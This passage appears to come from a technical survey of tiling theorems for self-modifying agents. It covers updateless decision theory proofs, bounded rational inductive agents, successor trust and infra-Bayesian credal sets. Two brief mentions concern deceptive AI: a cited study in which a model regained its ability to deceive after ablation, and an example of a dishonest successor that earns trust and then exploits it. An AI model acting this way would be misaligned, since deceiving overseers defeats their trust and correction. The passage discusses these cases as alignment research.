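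They also need the environment to be fair, since otherwise it could simply fine every agent that leaves itself alone. An environment may punish agents for walking east, because an agent can walk in another direction. It may not punish them for being written in C++ instead of Python. The assumption they call Policy Fairness makes this precise:

$$\text{if } \mathrm{eff}(\pi_1) = \mathrm{eff}(\pi_2), \text{ then } \mathbb{E}_p(u \mid \pi^* = \pi_1) = \mathbb{E}_p(u \mid \pi^* = \pi_2)$$

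Under Policy Fairness, two policies with the same effective behaviour must have the same expected utility. This leaves out gains in speed or energy use, which are among the most common reasons for changing a program. For example, a robot hard-wired to turn left at a fork might react a second sooner, or use less of its battery, than one that has to compute which way to turn.

### Theorems 1 and 2

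Under Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 doesn't strictly prefer any self-modifying policy (Theorem 1). A self-modifying policy behaves the same way as its effective policy, which contains no self-modification, so the two have the same expected utility. A self-modifying policy can therefore never be better than every other policy.

Every self-modifying policy ties with its effective version, however, so the agent may still rewrite itself out of indifference.

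The authors find the theorem unsatisfying for a different reason. UDT 1.1 chooses all its responses in one calculation, so there is no later decision for the agent to trust. Even if the agent repeats the calculation at each moment, it does no real reasoning about other versions of itself. A powerful agent couldn't work like this. With two possible actions for each of 300 observations, it would have to compare $2^{300}$ policies, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Real agents have to do some of their thinking when a situation arises, and the Vingean principle requires a predecessor to trust its successor without doing the successor's thinking in advance.

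UDT 1.0 is closer to this, because it considers each response separately and can be uncertain about the rest. But Demski and colleagues have to exclude games like the one with the buttons, which they do by assuming Policy Coordination. Under this assumption, if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, then the agent also rates each of that policy's responses at least as highly as the actual response when judging them separately. The red-pressing agent violates this because green-green is better than its actual policy, but it values green at 2 and red at 4.

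By Theorem 2, UDT 1.0 doesn't strictly prefer any self-modifying action under Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination. Suppose it did strictly prefer one after some observation $o$. Its actual policy would then include that action. By Policy Fairness, the effective version of the policy is just as good overall. By Policy Coordination, the effective version's response to $o$ must then look at least as good as the self-modifying action. But that response isn't a self-modification, which contradicts the assumption that the agent strictly prefers the self-modifying action.

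The proof is valid but explains little, because it assumes that the agent already judges its own decisions to be good. The agent's trust in itself doesn't depend on anything it knows about how it makes those decisions. Demski and colleagues call the assumption "bold and unjustifiable". They wanted a proof in which the agent reasons about its own decision procedure.

### Theorem 3, line by line

Theorem 3 has the same conclusion as Theorem 2 but uses five narrower assumptions. In the morning, the robot observes $o$ and could solder the wire. This action, $m$, forces the robot to respond to a later observation $o'$ (the fork) with $f$ ("turn left").

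$V(a)$ is the expected utility, according to the prior, if the robot does $a$ in the morning, and $V(a, b)$ is the expected utility if it also does $b$ at the fork. In what follows, $a$ ranges over the morning actions that aren't self-modifications, and $b$ over the possible responses at the fork.

The proof also uses two descriptions of a response at the fork. The robot can use these descriptions without knowing which turn they pick out:

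- $J$ is "the turn that belongs to the best combination of a morning action and a turn".
- $U$ is "the turn that UDT 1.0 will choose at the fork".

The proof has six lines:

1. $V(m) = V(\hat m, f)$, by Fine-Grained Fairness. Soldering the wire is worth exactly as much as pretending to solder it and then turning left anyway.
2. $V(\hat m, f) \le \max_a V(a, f)$, because pretending to solder is only one of the things the robot could do in the morning.
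3. $\max_a V(a, f) \le \max_b \max_a V(a, b)$, because turning left is only one of the possible turns.
4. $\max_b \max_a V(a, b) \le \max_a V(a, J)$, by Faith in Joint Argmax. The robot expects at least as much from "the best turn, whichever it is" as from the turn that is in fact best.
5. $\max_a V(a, J) = \max_a V(a, U)$, by Action Coordination. The robot is certain that the turn in the best combination is also the turn it will choose when it considers the fork separately.
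6. $\max_a V(a, U) = \max_a V(a)$, by Knowledge of Decision Procedure. The robot is already certain that it will follow UDT 1.0 at the fork, so supposing that it does so changes nothing.

Together, the six lines show that $V(m) \le \max_a V(a)$, so soldering the wire is no better than the best action the robot could take without altering itself.

The argument uses the fifth assumption, Limited Self-Modification, throughout. Under this assumption, each self-modifying action forces exactly one response, that response isn't itself a self-modification, and the action can't change the response to the agent's current observation. Without it, the robot couldn't replace soldering with a pretence and a single turn in line 1. Lines 4 and 5 also need the two observations to be different.

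The proof doesn't depend on whether the robot will turn left or right. The robot knows its decision rule but doesn't need to know which action the rule will produce, so the theorem satisfies the Vingean principle in a way that Theorem 1 doesn't.

Action Coordination still excludes the two-button game, where the best combination is green-green but the agent prefers red when it considers one press separately. However, it allows a lot of ordinary planning. Suppose an agent can pack a lunch in the morning and can buy one at noon. The best plan, packing without buying, is worth 10. Buying without packing is worth 8, doing both is worth 5, and doing neither is worth 0. If the agent thinks there is a 90 percent chance that it will pack, not buying has an expected value of 9 and buying has an expected value of 5.3, so not buying also looks best when the agent considers noon separately.

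An earlier version of the theorem, kept in an appendix, does not cover this case because it requires the best choice at noon to be the same whatever the agent supposes about the morning. Here the best choice depends on that supposition, since an agent that supposes it forgot to pack a lunch should buy one.

### Knowing how good an unknown choice will be

Line 4 is the doubtful one. Suppose the robot values turning left at 0.7 and turning right at 0.5, and that nothing it does in the morning affects these values. A robot that satisfies Faith in Joint Argmax must then value "whatever my maximization picks" at 0.7 or more.

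But suppose the robot hasn't worked out which turn its maximization will pick, and thinks left and right are equally likely. It then values the result at

$$0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.6$$

The robot solders a wire that forces it to turn left, because doing so is worth 0.7 and leaving itself free to choose is worth 0.6. It knows its decision rule, and knows that the rule picks the option with the higher value, but it rewrites itself because it isn't sure what the rule will output.

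Faith in Joint Argmax is easy to satisfy with two options, since anyone who has both numbers can see at once that 0.7 is larger. A logically omniscient robot would always satisfy it, because it would know that its maximization picks left and would value the result at 0.7. But a real agent might have a billion options, each with a value that takes an hour to calculate. To be sure that the best option is worth 0.7, it would normally have to evaluate them all, and by then it would also know which one it was going to choose. The assumption therefore doesn't require the agent to know its later action, but it does require knowledge that the agent could usually get only by working that action out.

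Demski and colleagues acknowledge this. They compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. A chess player can know roughly how good the move will be, because someone who usually wins from similar positions can expect to win from this one. But the assumption doesn't allow even a tiny shortfall. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* (*Tiling Without Omniscience* for short) replaces it with one that allows a shortfall that shrinks on average as the agent learns.

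The assumption allows the agent to overestimate the value of its own choices. A robot that valued its own choice at 0.9 would satisfy the assumption, but it would leave itself unchanged because it was overconfident. Theorem 3 shows that an agent has no wish to change itself, but the agent may still need to.

The robot that wires itself to turn left also gives up the chance to reconsider. If 0.7 and 0.5 are only rough estimates, a few more hours of calculation might show that turning right is worth 0.9, but the robot would still turn left.

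Lines 4 and 5 also have a more technical weakness. The descriptions $J$ and $U$ refer to the agent's own expectations and appear inside another of its expectations, so the agent must have sensible probabilities about its own probabilities. Christiano's probabilistic logic can handle some such reasoning, but no computer can run it.

### One response at a time, without fail

Limited Self-Modification is a severe restriction, as the authors say. A programmer who changes one line of a robot's code may alter its response to thousands of observations, and replacing the whole program could alter every response. Theorem 3 doesn't cover these changes, or actions whose effect depends on the robot's current policy, such as reversing whatever it would otherwise have done at the fork.

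A three-press version of the button game shows how much the restriction matters. The agent gets $10 for pressing green all three times and $5 for pressing red all three times. It is sure it presses red on the other two presses. If it supposes it pressed green on one of them, it is still sure it pressed red on the other.

No single modification helps this agent. If it presses green and modifies itself to press green on one other occasion, it expects to press red on the third and earn nothing. Action Coordination also holds, because red-red seems to be the best combination for any two of the presses. The agent meets all the conditions of Theorem 3 and has no wish to fix any one response. But if it could fix both of the other presses to green with one action, it would, because it would earn $10 instead of $5.

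Demski and colleagues suspect that they can relax the restriction a good deal, but they expect some limit to remain for agents that learn from experience. An agent can't learn how good it is to change itself permanently, because it never reaches a point where it has seen all the consequences. For example, a robot that wires itself to turn left at one fork can find out by evening whether this was a mistake, but one that wires itself to turn left at every fork forever will always have more forks ahead.

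The formalism also assumes that modifications always succeed. A soldering action forces its response with certainty, so the robot never has to consider that the iron might slip. Ordinary actions also can't alter the agent by accident. A robot that carries a heavy box past its own control unit may damage its circuits, but the theory assumes this action leaves the policy unchanged unless the designer has listed it as self-modifying.

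### UDT on a logical inductor

For an agent with limited computing power, Demski and colleagues would like to replace the prior $p$ with the prices of a logical inductor. It isn't obvious how to do this, because UDT chooses a response to each observation, but an inductor's beliefs also change as it computes, even when it observes nothing new. They therefore propose treating the agent's full list of beliefs as its observation, so that a policy gives an action for every possible list.

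UDT also requires a probability for each list. On any day, an inductor assigns meaningful prices to only finitely many sentences. A sentence stating all the prices for a later day is far longer than any of these, so the inductor assigns it no meaningful price.

Sam Eisenstat has suggested a repair called Bayesian Logical Induction, which the authors describe in an appendix. It leaves the prices of the shorter sentences as they are, apart from some rounding, and sets the prices of the longer ones so that each day's change in beliefs is an ordinary Bayesian update on learning the new price list. Suppose a sentence costs 50 cents today, and that tomorrow's list will price it at either 20 or 60 cents. Today's probabilities for the two lists must then be 1/4 and 3/4, because

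$$\tfrac14 \times 0.2 + \tfrac34 \times 0.6 = 0.5$$

This condition is too easy to satisfy, because an inductor could also satisfy it by being certain that tomorrow's prices will equal today's. Any price change would then be something it had thought impossible. Demski and colleagues conclude that Eisenstat's proposal leaves out some requirements of rationality.

They suggest two conditions. The first is that the expected total of two quantities should equal the sum of their separate expectations. The second is that an agent that believes a general claim should also believe its particular cases, including those too long for the inductor to have assigned probabilities to. They conjecture, but haven't proved, that some version of these conditions would allow UDT 1.0 to run on an inductor and would lead to a more realistic tiling theorem. An earlier attempt by Demski and Martín Soto produced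 a version of UDT that the paper describes as not very good, and it didn't yield a tiling theorem.

### Communication between instances

Demski's next paper on the problem, *Communication & Trust* (2025), began with a suggestion from Scott Garrabrant. Demski writes in his working notes (abramdemski, 2025) that he gave a talk about his tiling results at a conference at Carnegie Mellon University, and that Garrabrant became excited about improving the theorems by adding "communication" between instances of a UDT agent (the same agent at different decisions).

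The two-button game shows why communication could reduce the need for self-modification. Suppose that on the second occasion a light shows which button the agent pressed on the first. An agent that sees a green light knows that its response matters only if it has already pressed green. Pressing green again is then worth $10 and pressing red is worth nothing, so UDT 1.0 picks green. If the agent knows on the first occasion that it will do this, it can press green then too. It gets the full $10 by changing what its later self sees, without rewiring how that self chooses.

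The proof took several attempts. Demski's notes describe an informal sketch that was incorrect and then formal drafts that he discarded. He also used the project to test how much Anthropic's Claude 4 could help with the details of the theorem.

In his January 2026 post *Understanding Trust Project Update*, Demski calls the finished paper an incremental improvement. *Understanding Trust* treated self-modifications as a separate class of actions that always succeed and have known effects. In the new paper, the agent assigns every action some probability of disrupting the agent's computation, so soldering a wire and carrying a heavy box differ only in how likely they are to change what the agent does later. Self-modification can therefore fail, and the designer no longer has to list in advance which actions count as self-modifications.

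Demski was working on another tiling theorem in February 2026. In *Coherent Care* he writes that he isn't trying to argue that UDT is the perfect decision theory, but thinks people who don't see its appeal are missing something. He has also turned to agents that do update on what they learn. His mentor profile at MATS, a research training programme (*Abram Demski*), describes a project with two logical inductors, one representing the scientific and philosophical progress of humans and the other the progress of AI. The project aims to find out when one should trust the other. In *What comes with cheap math* he says he has been asking Claude to use Lean to check all the results of his work with Anson Berns.

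## Agents that judge successors by kept promises

A logical inductor has no rule for acting on its beliefs, and the obvious rule can fail when an agent has to value an option it is sure it won't take. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) avoids this problem with agents that face an endless series of choices and learn only from the rewards they receive, without considering what reward an untaken option would have given.

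To show why this helps, they describe a choice between two options. Option A pays 0.5 for certain. Option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A in this decision, and nothing otherwise. A logically omniscient agent knows which option it will choose. If it will choose A, then B is worth 1 and it should choose B. If it will choose B, then B is worth nothing and it should choose A. So no agent that chooses deterministically can follow the standard theory here. An agent that looks at its own past earnings has reason to choose A, because A has paid 0.5 every time the agent took it and B has never paid anything.

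### Promises and tests

In each round $t$, the agent sees a finite list of options, picks one, and receives a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. Before the reward arrives, the agent also states an estimate $e_t$ of $r_t$.

In this theory, a hypothesis recommends an option for each round and promises a reward $h_t$ for taking it. For example, a hypothesis might recommend taking the motorway when it rains and promise a reward of 0.8. The agent considers a fixed set of hypotheses, such as all those that a computer can compute within a certain time limit.

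Oesterheld and colleagues place two requirements on the agent. First, it must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run:

$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t - r_t) \le 0$$

This is a weak condition by itself. An agent could take the worst option every time and satisfy it by expecting very little.

The second requirement concerns hypotheses that promise more than the agent's own estimate. If $h_t > e_t$, the agent is said to reject the hypothesis in round $t$. It may reject any hypothesis a finite number of times without giving a reason. To go on rejecting it forever, the agent must have tested it, which means taking the option it recommended. If $M$ is the set of test rounds, the hypothesis's record after $T$ rounds is

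$$\ell_T = \sum_{t \in M,\; t \le T} (r_t - h_t)$$

The record rises when a reward exceeds the promise and falls when a reward is below it. If the agent rejects a hypothesis infinitely often, the record in those rounds must fall towards minus infinity. A bounded rational inductive agent, or BRIA, meets this requirement for every hypothesis in its set and doesn't overestimate.

An agent that meets both requirements can't keep rejecting a hypothesis that keeps its promises, so its estimates must eventually be at least as high as those promises. Since it doesn't overestimate, it must then earn that much on average, either by following the hypothesis or by doing something better.

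Without promises, an agent that follows whichever advice has earned the most can end up preferring worse advice. Suppose that on odd days the agent can choose between 0.2 and 0.4, and on even days between 0.6 and 0.9. One rule is to take the largest number. Another is to take the smallest number above a half, if there is one. If the agent tests the first rule only on odd days and the second only on even days, the first averages 0.4 and the second 0.6, so the agent will prefer the worse rule. With promises, the first rule can promise exactly the largest number on offer. It always keeps that promise, so the agent can't reject it for long.

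### An auction between hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that BRIAs exist by building one that holds an auction in every round. Each hypothesis has some wealth and bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, which shrinks over time but adds up to infinity.

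Suppose a delivery robot can take a canal path, which always earns 0.6, or a hill road, which always earns 0.3. One hypothesis recommends the canal and promises 0.6, while another recommends the hill and promises 0.9. Each hypothesis starts with a wealth of 1 and receives an allowance of $0.1/t$ after round $t$.

| Round | Canal bid | Hill bid | Route taken | Reward | Hill hypothesis's wealth afterwards |
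|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 | Hill | 0.3 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | Canal | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.55 | Canal | 0.6 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.58 | Canal | 0.6 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.61 | Hill | 0.3 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.32 | Canal | 0.6 | 0.34 |

The hill hypothesis loses most of its wealth in round 1 and can't win again until its allowance has brought its wealth back above 0.6. Its third test comes in round 92 and its fourth around round 1,840. Each test lowers its record by 0.6, so the record falls without limit, as the definition requires. The robot spends a smaller and smaller share of its time on the hill. Over the first 92 rounds, it overestimates its reward by only 0.013 on average.

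Because the tests never stop entirely, the robot can discover that the hill road has improved, but this may take a long time. If the road started yielding 0.9 in round 100, the robot wouldn't notice until around round 1,840.

The auction needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses in it, and every BRIA needs some extra time. If an agent needed no more computing time than its hypotheses, one of them could compute the agent's choice in advance, recommend a different option, and promise a reward of 1. The agent would keep rejecting this hypothesis without ever following its recommendation, so it would never test it.

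### Lotteries and games

In another example from Oesterheld and colleagues, the agent chooses each round between a fixed sum $x_t$ and a ticket that pays the binary digit of π at position $2^t$. If the agent can't predict these digits, it should take the ticket when $x_t$ is below 0.5 and the sum when $x_t$ is above 0.5.

A BRIA learns to do this. The hypothesis "take the sum, and expect $x_t$" always keeps its promise, so the agent's estimate must be at least $x_t$ in all but finitely many rounds. The hypothesis "take the ticket, and expect 0.49" earns about 0.5 on average when the agent tests it, so the estimate must eventually be at least 0.49 too. The same argument applies to 0.499 and every other number below 0.5. In the long run the agent must therefore earn at least the larger of $x_t$ and 0.5 on average, which requires choosing correctly in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

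The general theorems cover options with a guaranteed minimum payoff and options with random or pseudo-random payoffs. If the agent's hypotheses can efficiently identify such an option and compute its minimum or average payoff, the agent will earn at least that much on average in the limit. Pseudo-random payoffs must be unpredictable to any algorithm with the agent's computing budget, not just to its hypotheses, because the agent decides which rounds to use as tests.

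These agents also learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem, but agents that minimize regret, the gap between what they earned and what the best option would have earned, may not. Let $p$ be the probability that an agent takes one box. Suppose taking one box pays $\frac14 + \frac{p}{2}$ and taking both pays $\frac{p}{4}$ more. An agent that always takes one box earns 0.75, but its regret is 0.25 because taking both would have paid 1. An agent that always takes both earns 0.25 and has no regret. Oesterheld and colleagues think it undesirable for a theory of rationality to require the smaller reward.

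Their folk theorem describes what can happen when two BRIAs play a game against each other. In a prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player gets 0.7 if both cooperate and 0.3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets nothing. A player can guarantee itself 0.3 by defecting and, by the theorem, each BRIA will earn at least this much on average in the limit. In addition, for any mixture of outcomes that gives both players more than 0.3, there are BRIAs whose play comes as close to that mixture as you like. So two BRIAs can cooperate almost all the time, even though each aims only at the reward in the current round.

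Surprisingly, the hypothesis "defect, and expect 1" doesn't break up this arrangement. In the proof, each player tests it only in occasional rounds when the other player also defects. It then earns 0.3 instead of 1, so its record falls by 0.7. The definition of a BRIA requires the tests to go on forever, but the test rounds don't have to be typical. The same freedom allows BRIAs that hardly ever cooperate and do much worse. For example, the theorem allows a mixture of 99 percent mutual defection and 1 percent mutual cooperation, because it gives each player 0.304.

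### Letting another program decide

Oesterheld and colleagues don't discuss successors, but their theorems apply to them if one of the options in each round is "let program $S$ decide". The agent can then treat "let $S$ decide, and expect a reward of 0.69" as a hypothesis like any other.

Suppose the agent runs a warehouse and its own methods earn 0.55 per round. $S$ earns 0.7 on average, but the agent can't predict the ups and downs in its earnings or which stock it will order on Thursday. The hypothesis still keeps its promise on average, so the agent can't reject it forever, and by the theorems on random payoffs the agent will earn at least 0.7 on average in the limit. If $S$ earned only 0.5, the hypothesis's record would fall without limit and the agent could go on rejecting it. In both cases the agent judges $S$ without predicting its actions, as the Vingean principle requires.

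The agent also doesn't need enough computing power to run $S$. A hypothesis that worked out every decision $S$ would make might take far too much computation for the agent to consider. "Let $S$ decide" takes almost none, because $S$ does the computation itself after the agent hands over the decision. This is an advantage over the logical inductor's way of learning from a track record, which requires an efficient program that generates the claims.

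$S$ could also make its own promises. An option's description can include other information, so $S$ might attach a forecast of 0.9 to a decision about stock and 0.2 to one about hiring. The agent would then use the hypothesis "let $S$ decide, and expect whatever $S$ forecasts" to decide when to rely on $S$.

A dishonest program could take advantage of this. Suppose $S$ forecasts 0.56 for a thousand rounds, just enough to outbid the agent's own methods, and earns 0.7 each time. In the auction, the hypothesis gains 0.14 per round and accumulates about 140 in wealth. $S$ can then forecast 1 and earn nothing for about 140 rounds, and the agent will follow it throughout. The agent's average over all these rounds is about 0.61, still more than the 0.55 it would have earned by itself. The theorems still hold, but they don't rule out a long run of failures after a long run of successes.

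Another weakness is that each reward counts only towards the round in which it arrives. If $S$ sells the warehouse's forklifts, it may make a large profit today and leave the agent with worse options for years, but those later losses don't lower $S$'s record. The designers could treat a whole year as one round, but then the agent would get only one test a year. The agent must also be able to take back control of the next decision from $S$, which it can't do after replacing itself permanently.

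Stuart Russell and his colleagues took a different approach to bounded rationality, calling a program boundedly optimal if, roughly, it is the best of all the programs that fit certain computational limits. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that this moves the decision problem from the agent to its designer, who may find the best program very hard to identify and may run into the same paradoxes of self-reference. A BRIA is easier to construct, but its good behavior is guaranteed only in the limit.

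### Updateless agents that learn to value their own choices

*Tiling Without Omniscience*, a note from 2026, combines BRIAs with updateless decision theory. It is on the website of Ed, a mathematics PhD student at the National Academy of Sciences who works on AI alignment and quantitative finance. Ed's other projects include a paper on cyclic ablation, evidently *Cyclic Ablation* (2025), in which a model regained its ability to deceive within a few rounds of training each time the experimenters tried to remove it.

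The note weakens an assumption in Theorem 3 of Demski and colleagues, that an agent never undervalues its own maximization. The robot that solders a wire to force a left turn breaks this assumption, because it values turning left at 0.7 but its own choice of turn at only 0.6. Ed allows an agent to undervalue its maximization by up to some amount $\varepsilon$. If $V(m)$ is the value of the self-modifying action $m$, and $a$ ranges over the actions that aren't self-modifications, the conclusion becomes

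$$V(m) \le \max_a V(a) + \varepsilon$$

The original proof uses the assumption in only one of its six lines, and the other lines don't multiply the error, so an error of 0.1 at that line is still 0.1 at the end. The robot's preference for soldering is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, so the bound can't be any tighter. If the robot could solder several different wires, $\varepsilon$ would have to be large enough for the worst of them.

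The note handles errors in two other lines of the proof similarly. The original proof assumes that the robot is certain of its own decision rule, and certain that the best turn in the best overall plan is also the turn it will choose at the fork. If the robot doubts either, the error is at most the sum of its probabilities of being wrong before and after the proof replaces one supposition with another. With probabilities of 2 and 3 percent, for example, the error is at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. This error also adds to the total without growing.

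An error that never shrank would leave the robot with a permanent reason to rewire itself. Ed's second theorem therefore has the agent face the same problem forever. Its possible plans are pairs consisting of a morning action $a$ and a turn $b$, and each pair has a fixed value $w(a,b)$. There are finitely many pairs, and the best is worth $v$. The theorem also assumes that the rewards from each pair average out to its value, including over the rounds in which the agent tests it. The proof goes as follows:

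1. For each pair, take the hypothesis that recommends the pair and promises $w(a,b) - \delta$, where $\delta$ is a small positive number.
2. When the agent tests this hypothesis, it earns $w(a,b)$ on average, which is more than the promise. The record can't fall to minus infinity, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often.
3. This is true of the best pair too, so the agent's estimates must eventually stay at or above $v - \delta$, however small $\delta$ is.
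4. The agent doesn't overestimate, so its average reward must be at least $v$ in the limit.
5. No pair is worth more than $v$, so the average gap between $v$ and the value of the agent's chosen pair tends to zero.

These steps are sound, and they also limit how often the agent can choose a worse pair. If the best pair is worth at least 0.1 more than any other, and the average gap over a million rounds is 0.001, then the agent chose a worse pair in at most 1 percent of those rounds.

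However, the gap in the second theorem is not quite the same as the $\varepsilon$ in the first, because the first theorem concerns the value that the robot expects its own choice to have, and the second concerns the value that the choice actually has. A robot could always choose well and still expect its choices to have low value. The note treats the two as the same quantity. Step 3 mostly connects them by showing that the agent can't keep estimating its own choices at less than $v$. But the tiling proof uses expectations from a logical inductor, and someone would have to show that these agree with the estimates in step 3. Oesterheld and colleagues only conjecture that logical inductors, with some added pseudo-randomness, could be used to construct BRIAs.

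An average gap that tends to zero also allows occasional large errors. Suppose the gap is 0.5 in rounds 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and zero in all the others. The average over the first million rounds is less than 0.000004, but there are infinitely many rounds in which the robot might want to solder the wire. If it does so once and can't remove the wire, the low average doesn't help.

### Independence or exploration

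Completing the tiling theorem requires that the robot's best turn be the same whether the robot considers the turn separately or as part of a plan. The note's first way of ensuring this is to make two assumptions about the table of values. One is that the same morning action is best whichever way the robot turns later. The other, independence, is that supposing a different morning action doesn't change the robot's probabilities for the turn.

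Four values given in the note show why the first assumption isn't enough. To make them concrete, suppose the robot's morning action is whether to charge its battery:

| | Turn left | Turn right |
|---|---|---|
| Charge | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Don't charge | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Charging is better by 0.1 in both columns. But suppose the robot believes that it will turn right if it charges and left if it doesn't. It then values charging at 0.2 and not charging at 0.8, so it doesn't charge.

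The assumption of a single best morning action is quite restrictive. It rules out the lunch example, because packing a lunch is best only if the agent isn't going to buy one. Theorem 3 of Demski and colleagues can handle that example. One version in the note drops independence and requires only that the morning action the agent actually chooses is best in every case. That version also excludes the lunch example, and it may leave the agent with a plan worse than the best one available.

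The note's other route, exploration, needs no assumption about the pattern of values in the table. The agent commits itself to trying every pair infinitely often, but in a smaller and smaller fraction of rounds. The robot can learn what soldering the wire is worth without soldering it. By the fairness assumption, soldering is worth exactly as much as pretending to solder and then turning left, which is one of the ordinary pairs in the table, so the robot can try that pair and see what it earns. No modification can be worth more than $v$, and the average value of the agent's own choices tends to $v$, so its average preference for modifying itself tends to zero.

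*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* tried to prove a similar theorem earlier, but its argument relied on the agent always choosing the option with the highest value, which isn't true when the agent explores. Ed's theorem still holds because exploratory rounds become rare and the theorem is only about averages. In those rounds, the agent may well prefer a modification that forces the best action. An agent that could cancel the whole commitment at once might do so, since Everitt and colleagues found that an agent may remove its tendency to explore if exploring lowers its expected utility. The note takes the commitment as given and allows only modifications that change one response.

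### Stable values and shared beliefs

*Tiling Without Omniscience* also claims that its conditions on the agent's beliefs are necessary as well as sufficient. The proof of necessity doesn't work as written. Suppose the agent chooses the best pair, worth 0.8, except in rare trials of another pair. The table lists the other pair at 0.5, but it gives a reward of 0.4 in every trial. This mismatch violates one of the conditions, but the agent is still right to stay with the best pair and has no reason to modify itself.

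A more serious gap concerns pairs that the agent seldom tries. The later theorems need its estimates for these pairs to be accurate on average over all rounds, but the stated condition covers only the rounds in which the agent tries them, which might be just rounds 1, 10, 100 and so on. The gap could be filled if the agent estimated each value by averaging its past rewards, because the values never change. The note would have to add an assumption like this.

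Constant values are a strong requirement in a theory about successors. If the later self keeps learning, "leave the turn to my later self" may be worth 0.5 this year and 0.9 next year, which would make old trials misleading. The table must also be small enough to explore. A thousand possible actions in the morning and a thousand at the fork make a million pairs, and trying each pair a hundred times takes a hundred million rounds.

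The exploration route also relies on fairness to measure a modification without carrying it out. A commenter on *In defense of open minded UDT* discusses a closely related assumption, that an action has the same correlations with the rest of the world as an earlier self-modification that forces it. The commenter calls this a big assumption, but one of the sort that a justification of UDT would probably need. It fails if someone can see inside the robot, for example if a customer X-rays its circuits and pays more when a wire guarantees the left turn. Pretending to solder might then earn 0.5 in every trial, while actually soldering would earn 0.8. The robot would leave its circuits as they are, because its trials measured only the pretending. Letting $S$ decide doesn't have this problem, since the agent tests $S$ itself.

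The successor in Ed's theorems also shares its predecessor's beliefs. When the robot decides in the morning whether to leave the turn to its later self, it values that turn using its morning probabilities. It doesn't consider that the later self may have computed more and changed its mind. The robot therefore doesn't need beliefs about its own future beliefs, but its later self is also no better informed than its earlier one.

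Ed leaves open the case where the successor has its own logical inductor, and so its own probabilities. The proof would then have to compare two sets of probabilities, and Ed expects that part to need rewriting. MATS lists a project for Demski on when one inductor should trust another, which addresses the same difficulty. Ed suggests borrowing the idea of communication from Demski's 2025 paper. The predecessor would tell its successor which events and values its decisions depend on, and what standards beliefs about them must meet, rather than trying to predict what the successor will do.

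## Guarantees without a true hypothesis: infra-Bayesian agents with a computer

Ed's theorems cover a successor that shares its predecessor's beliefs and chooses from a small table of fixed values. Vanessa Kosoy starts instead from the case where none of the predecessor's hypotheses matches what the successor will do. In a 2021 interview with Filan, she said that an agent that wants to improve itself has to think about itself, but is too big to be one of its own hypotheses.

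*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* concludes that every setting with self-modification is non-realizable, which is too strong for very simple successors. An agent that could replace itself with a table of ten fixed responses can work out exactly what the table will do. A commenter on the article points out that an agent can sometimes identify a process it can't simulate. Suppose a machine takes a network and outputs the size of either the largest group of points that are all connected to one another or the largest group with no connections between them. Both sizes are infeasible to compute for large networks. But if you give the machine 50 points that are all connected to one another, it must output 50 in the first case and 1 in the second, so a single test shows which machine you have. A reply to the comment calls such cases contrived. The test also doesn't help you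 predict what the machine will output for the next large network.

### How a bad model of one thing spoils another

In her 2022 interview with Filan, Kosoy described an infinite sequence of bits where an agent has a correct hypothesis about the even-numbered bits but not the odd-numbered ones. A Bayesian agent may then fail to learn the even-numbered bits too.

Suppose each even bit is a 1 with probability 0.6, and every odd bit happens to be a 1. The agent starts with two equally likely hypotheses:

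| Hypothesis | Probability that an even bit is 1 | Probability that an odd bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.75 |

A is right about the even bits, and both are wrong about the odd bits. Five even bits typically include three 1s and two 0s, which multiplies the odds in favour of A by 1.5. But five odd bits multiply the odds in favour of B by $(0.75/0.5)^5 = 1.5^5$, or about 7.6. So every ten bits typically multiply the odds in favour of B by about 5. After 100 bits the agent will typically think B is about 11 million times as likely as A. It will then bet that each even bit is a 0 and lose 60 percent of those bets.

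The agent could avoid this by treating the even and odd bits as unrelated and learning about each separately. But its designer would have to know in advance which parts of the world the agent can learn about.

### The worst case over a set

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave part of the world unspecified, because it is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. For example, the agent can replace A with the set of all distributions in which each even bit is 1 with probability 0.6, whatever the odd bits are, and B with the corresponding set for 0.4. The odd bits fit both sets equally well, so only the even bits can show which is right.

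Formally, the simplest kind of infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a credal set $K$, which is a nonempty, closed and convex set of distributions. "Convex" means that if two distributions are in the set, so is every weighted average of them. The agent values an action at its lowest expected utility over the set:

$$V_K(a) = \min_{P \in K} \sum_w P(w \mid a)\, u(w)$$

It then takes the action with the highest value. This is the maximin rule.

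Suppose an agent knows only that the probability of rain is between 0.3 and 0.45. It can have one of these:

| Option | Expected payoff | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| A ticket that pays 10 if it rains | 3 to 4.5 | 3 |
| A ticket that pays 10 if it stays dry | 5.5 to 7 | 5.5 |
| A certain 6 | 6 | 6 |

The agent takes the certain 6. A Bayesian who used the midpoint of the range, 0.375, would value the dry-weather ticket at 6.25 and choose the ticket instead.

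If the true distribution is in the set, the agent's expected utility is at least the minimum it calculated over the set. Kosoy told Filan that averaging over the set would lose this guarantee. The average is a single distribution, and a Bayesian has guarantees only for environments that match something in its prior.

An agent can also have several sets and assign ordinary probabilities to them. If it assigns probability 0.8 to the earlier rain hypothesis and 0.2 to a hypothesis that it never rains, the dry-weather ticket is worth 0.8 × 5.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6.4, so the agent then prefers the ticket.

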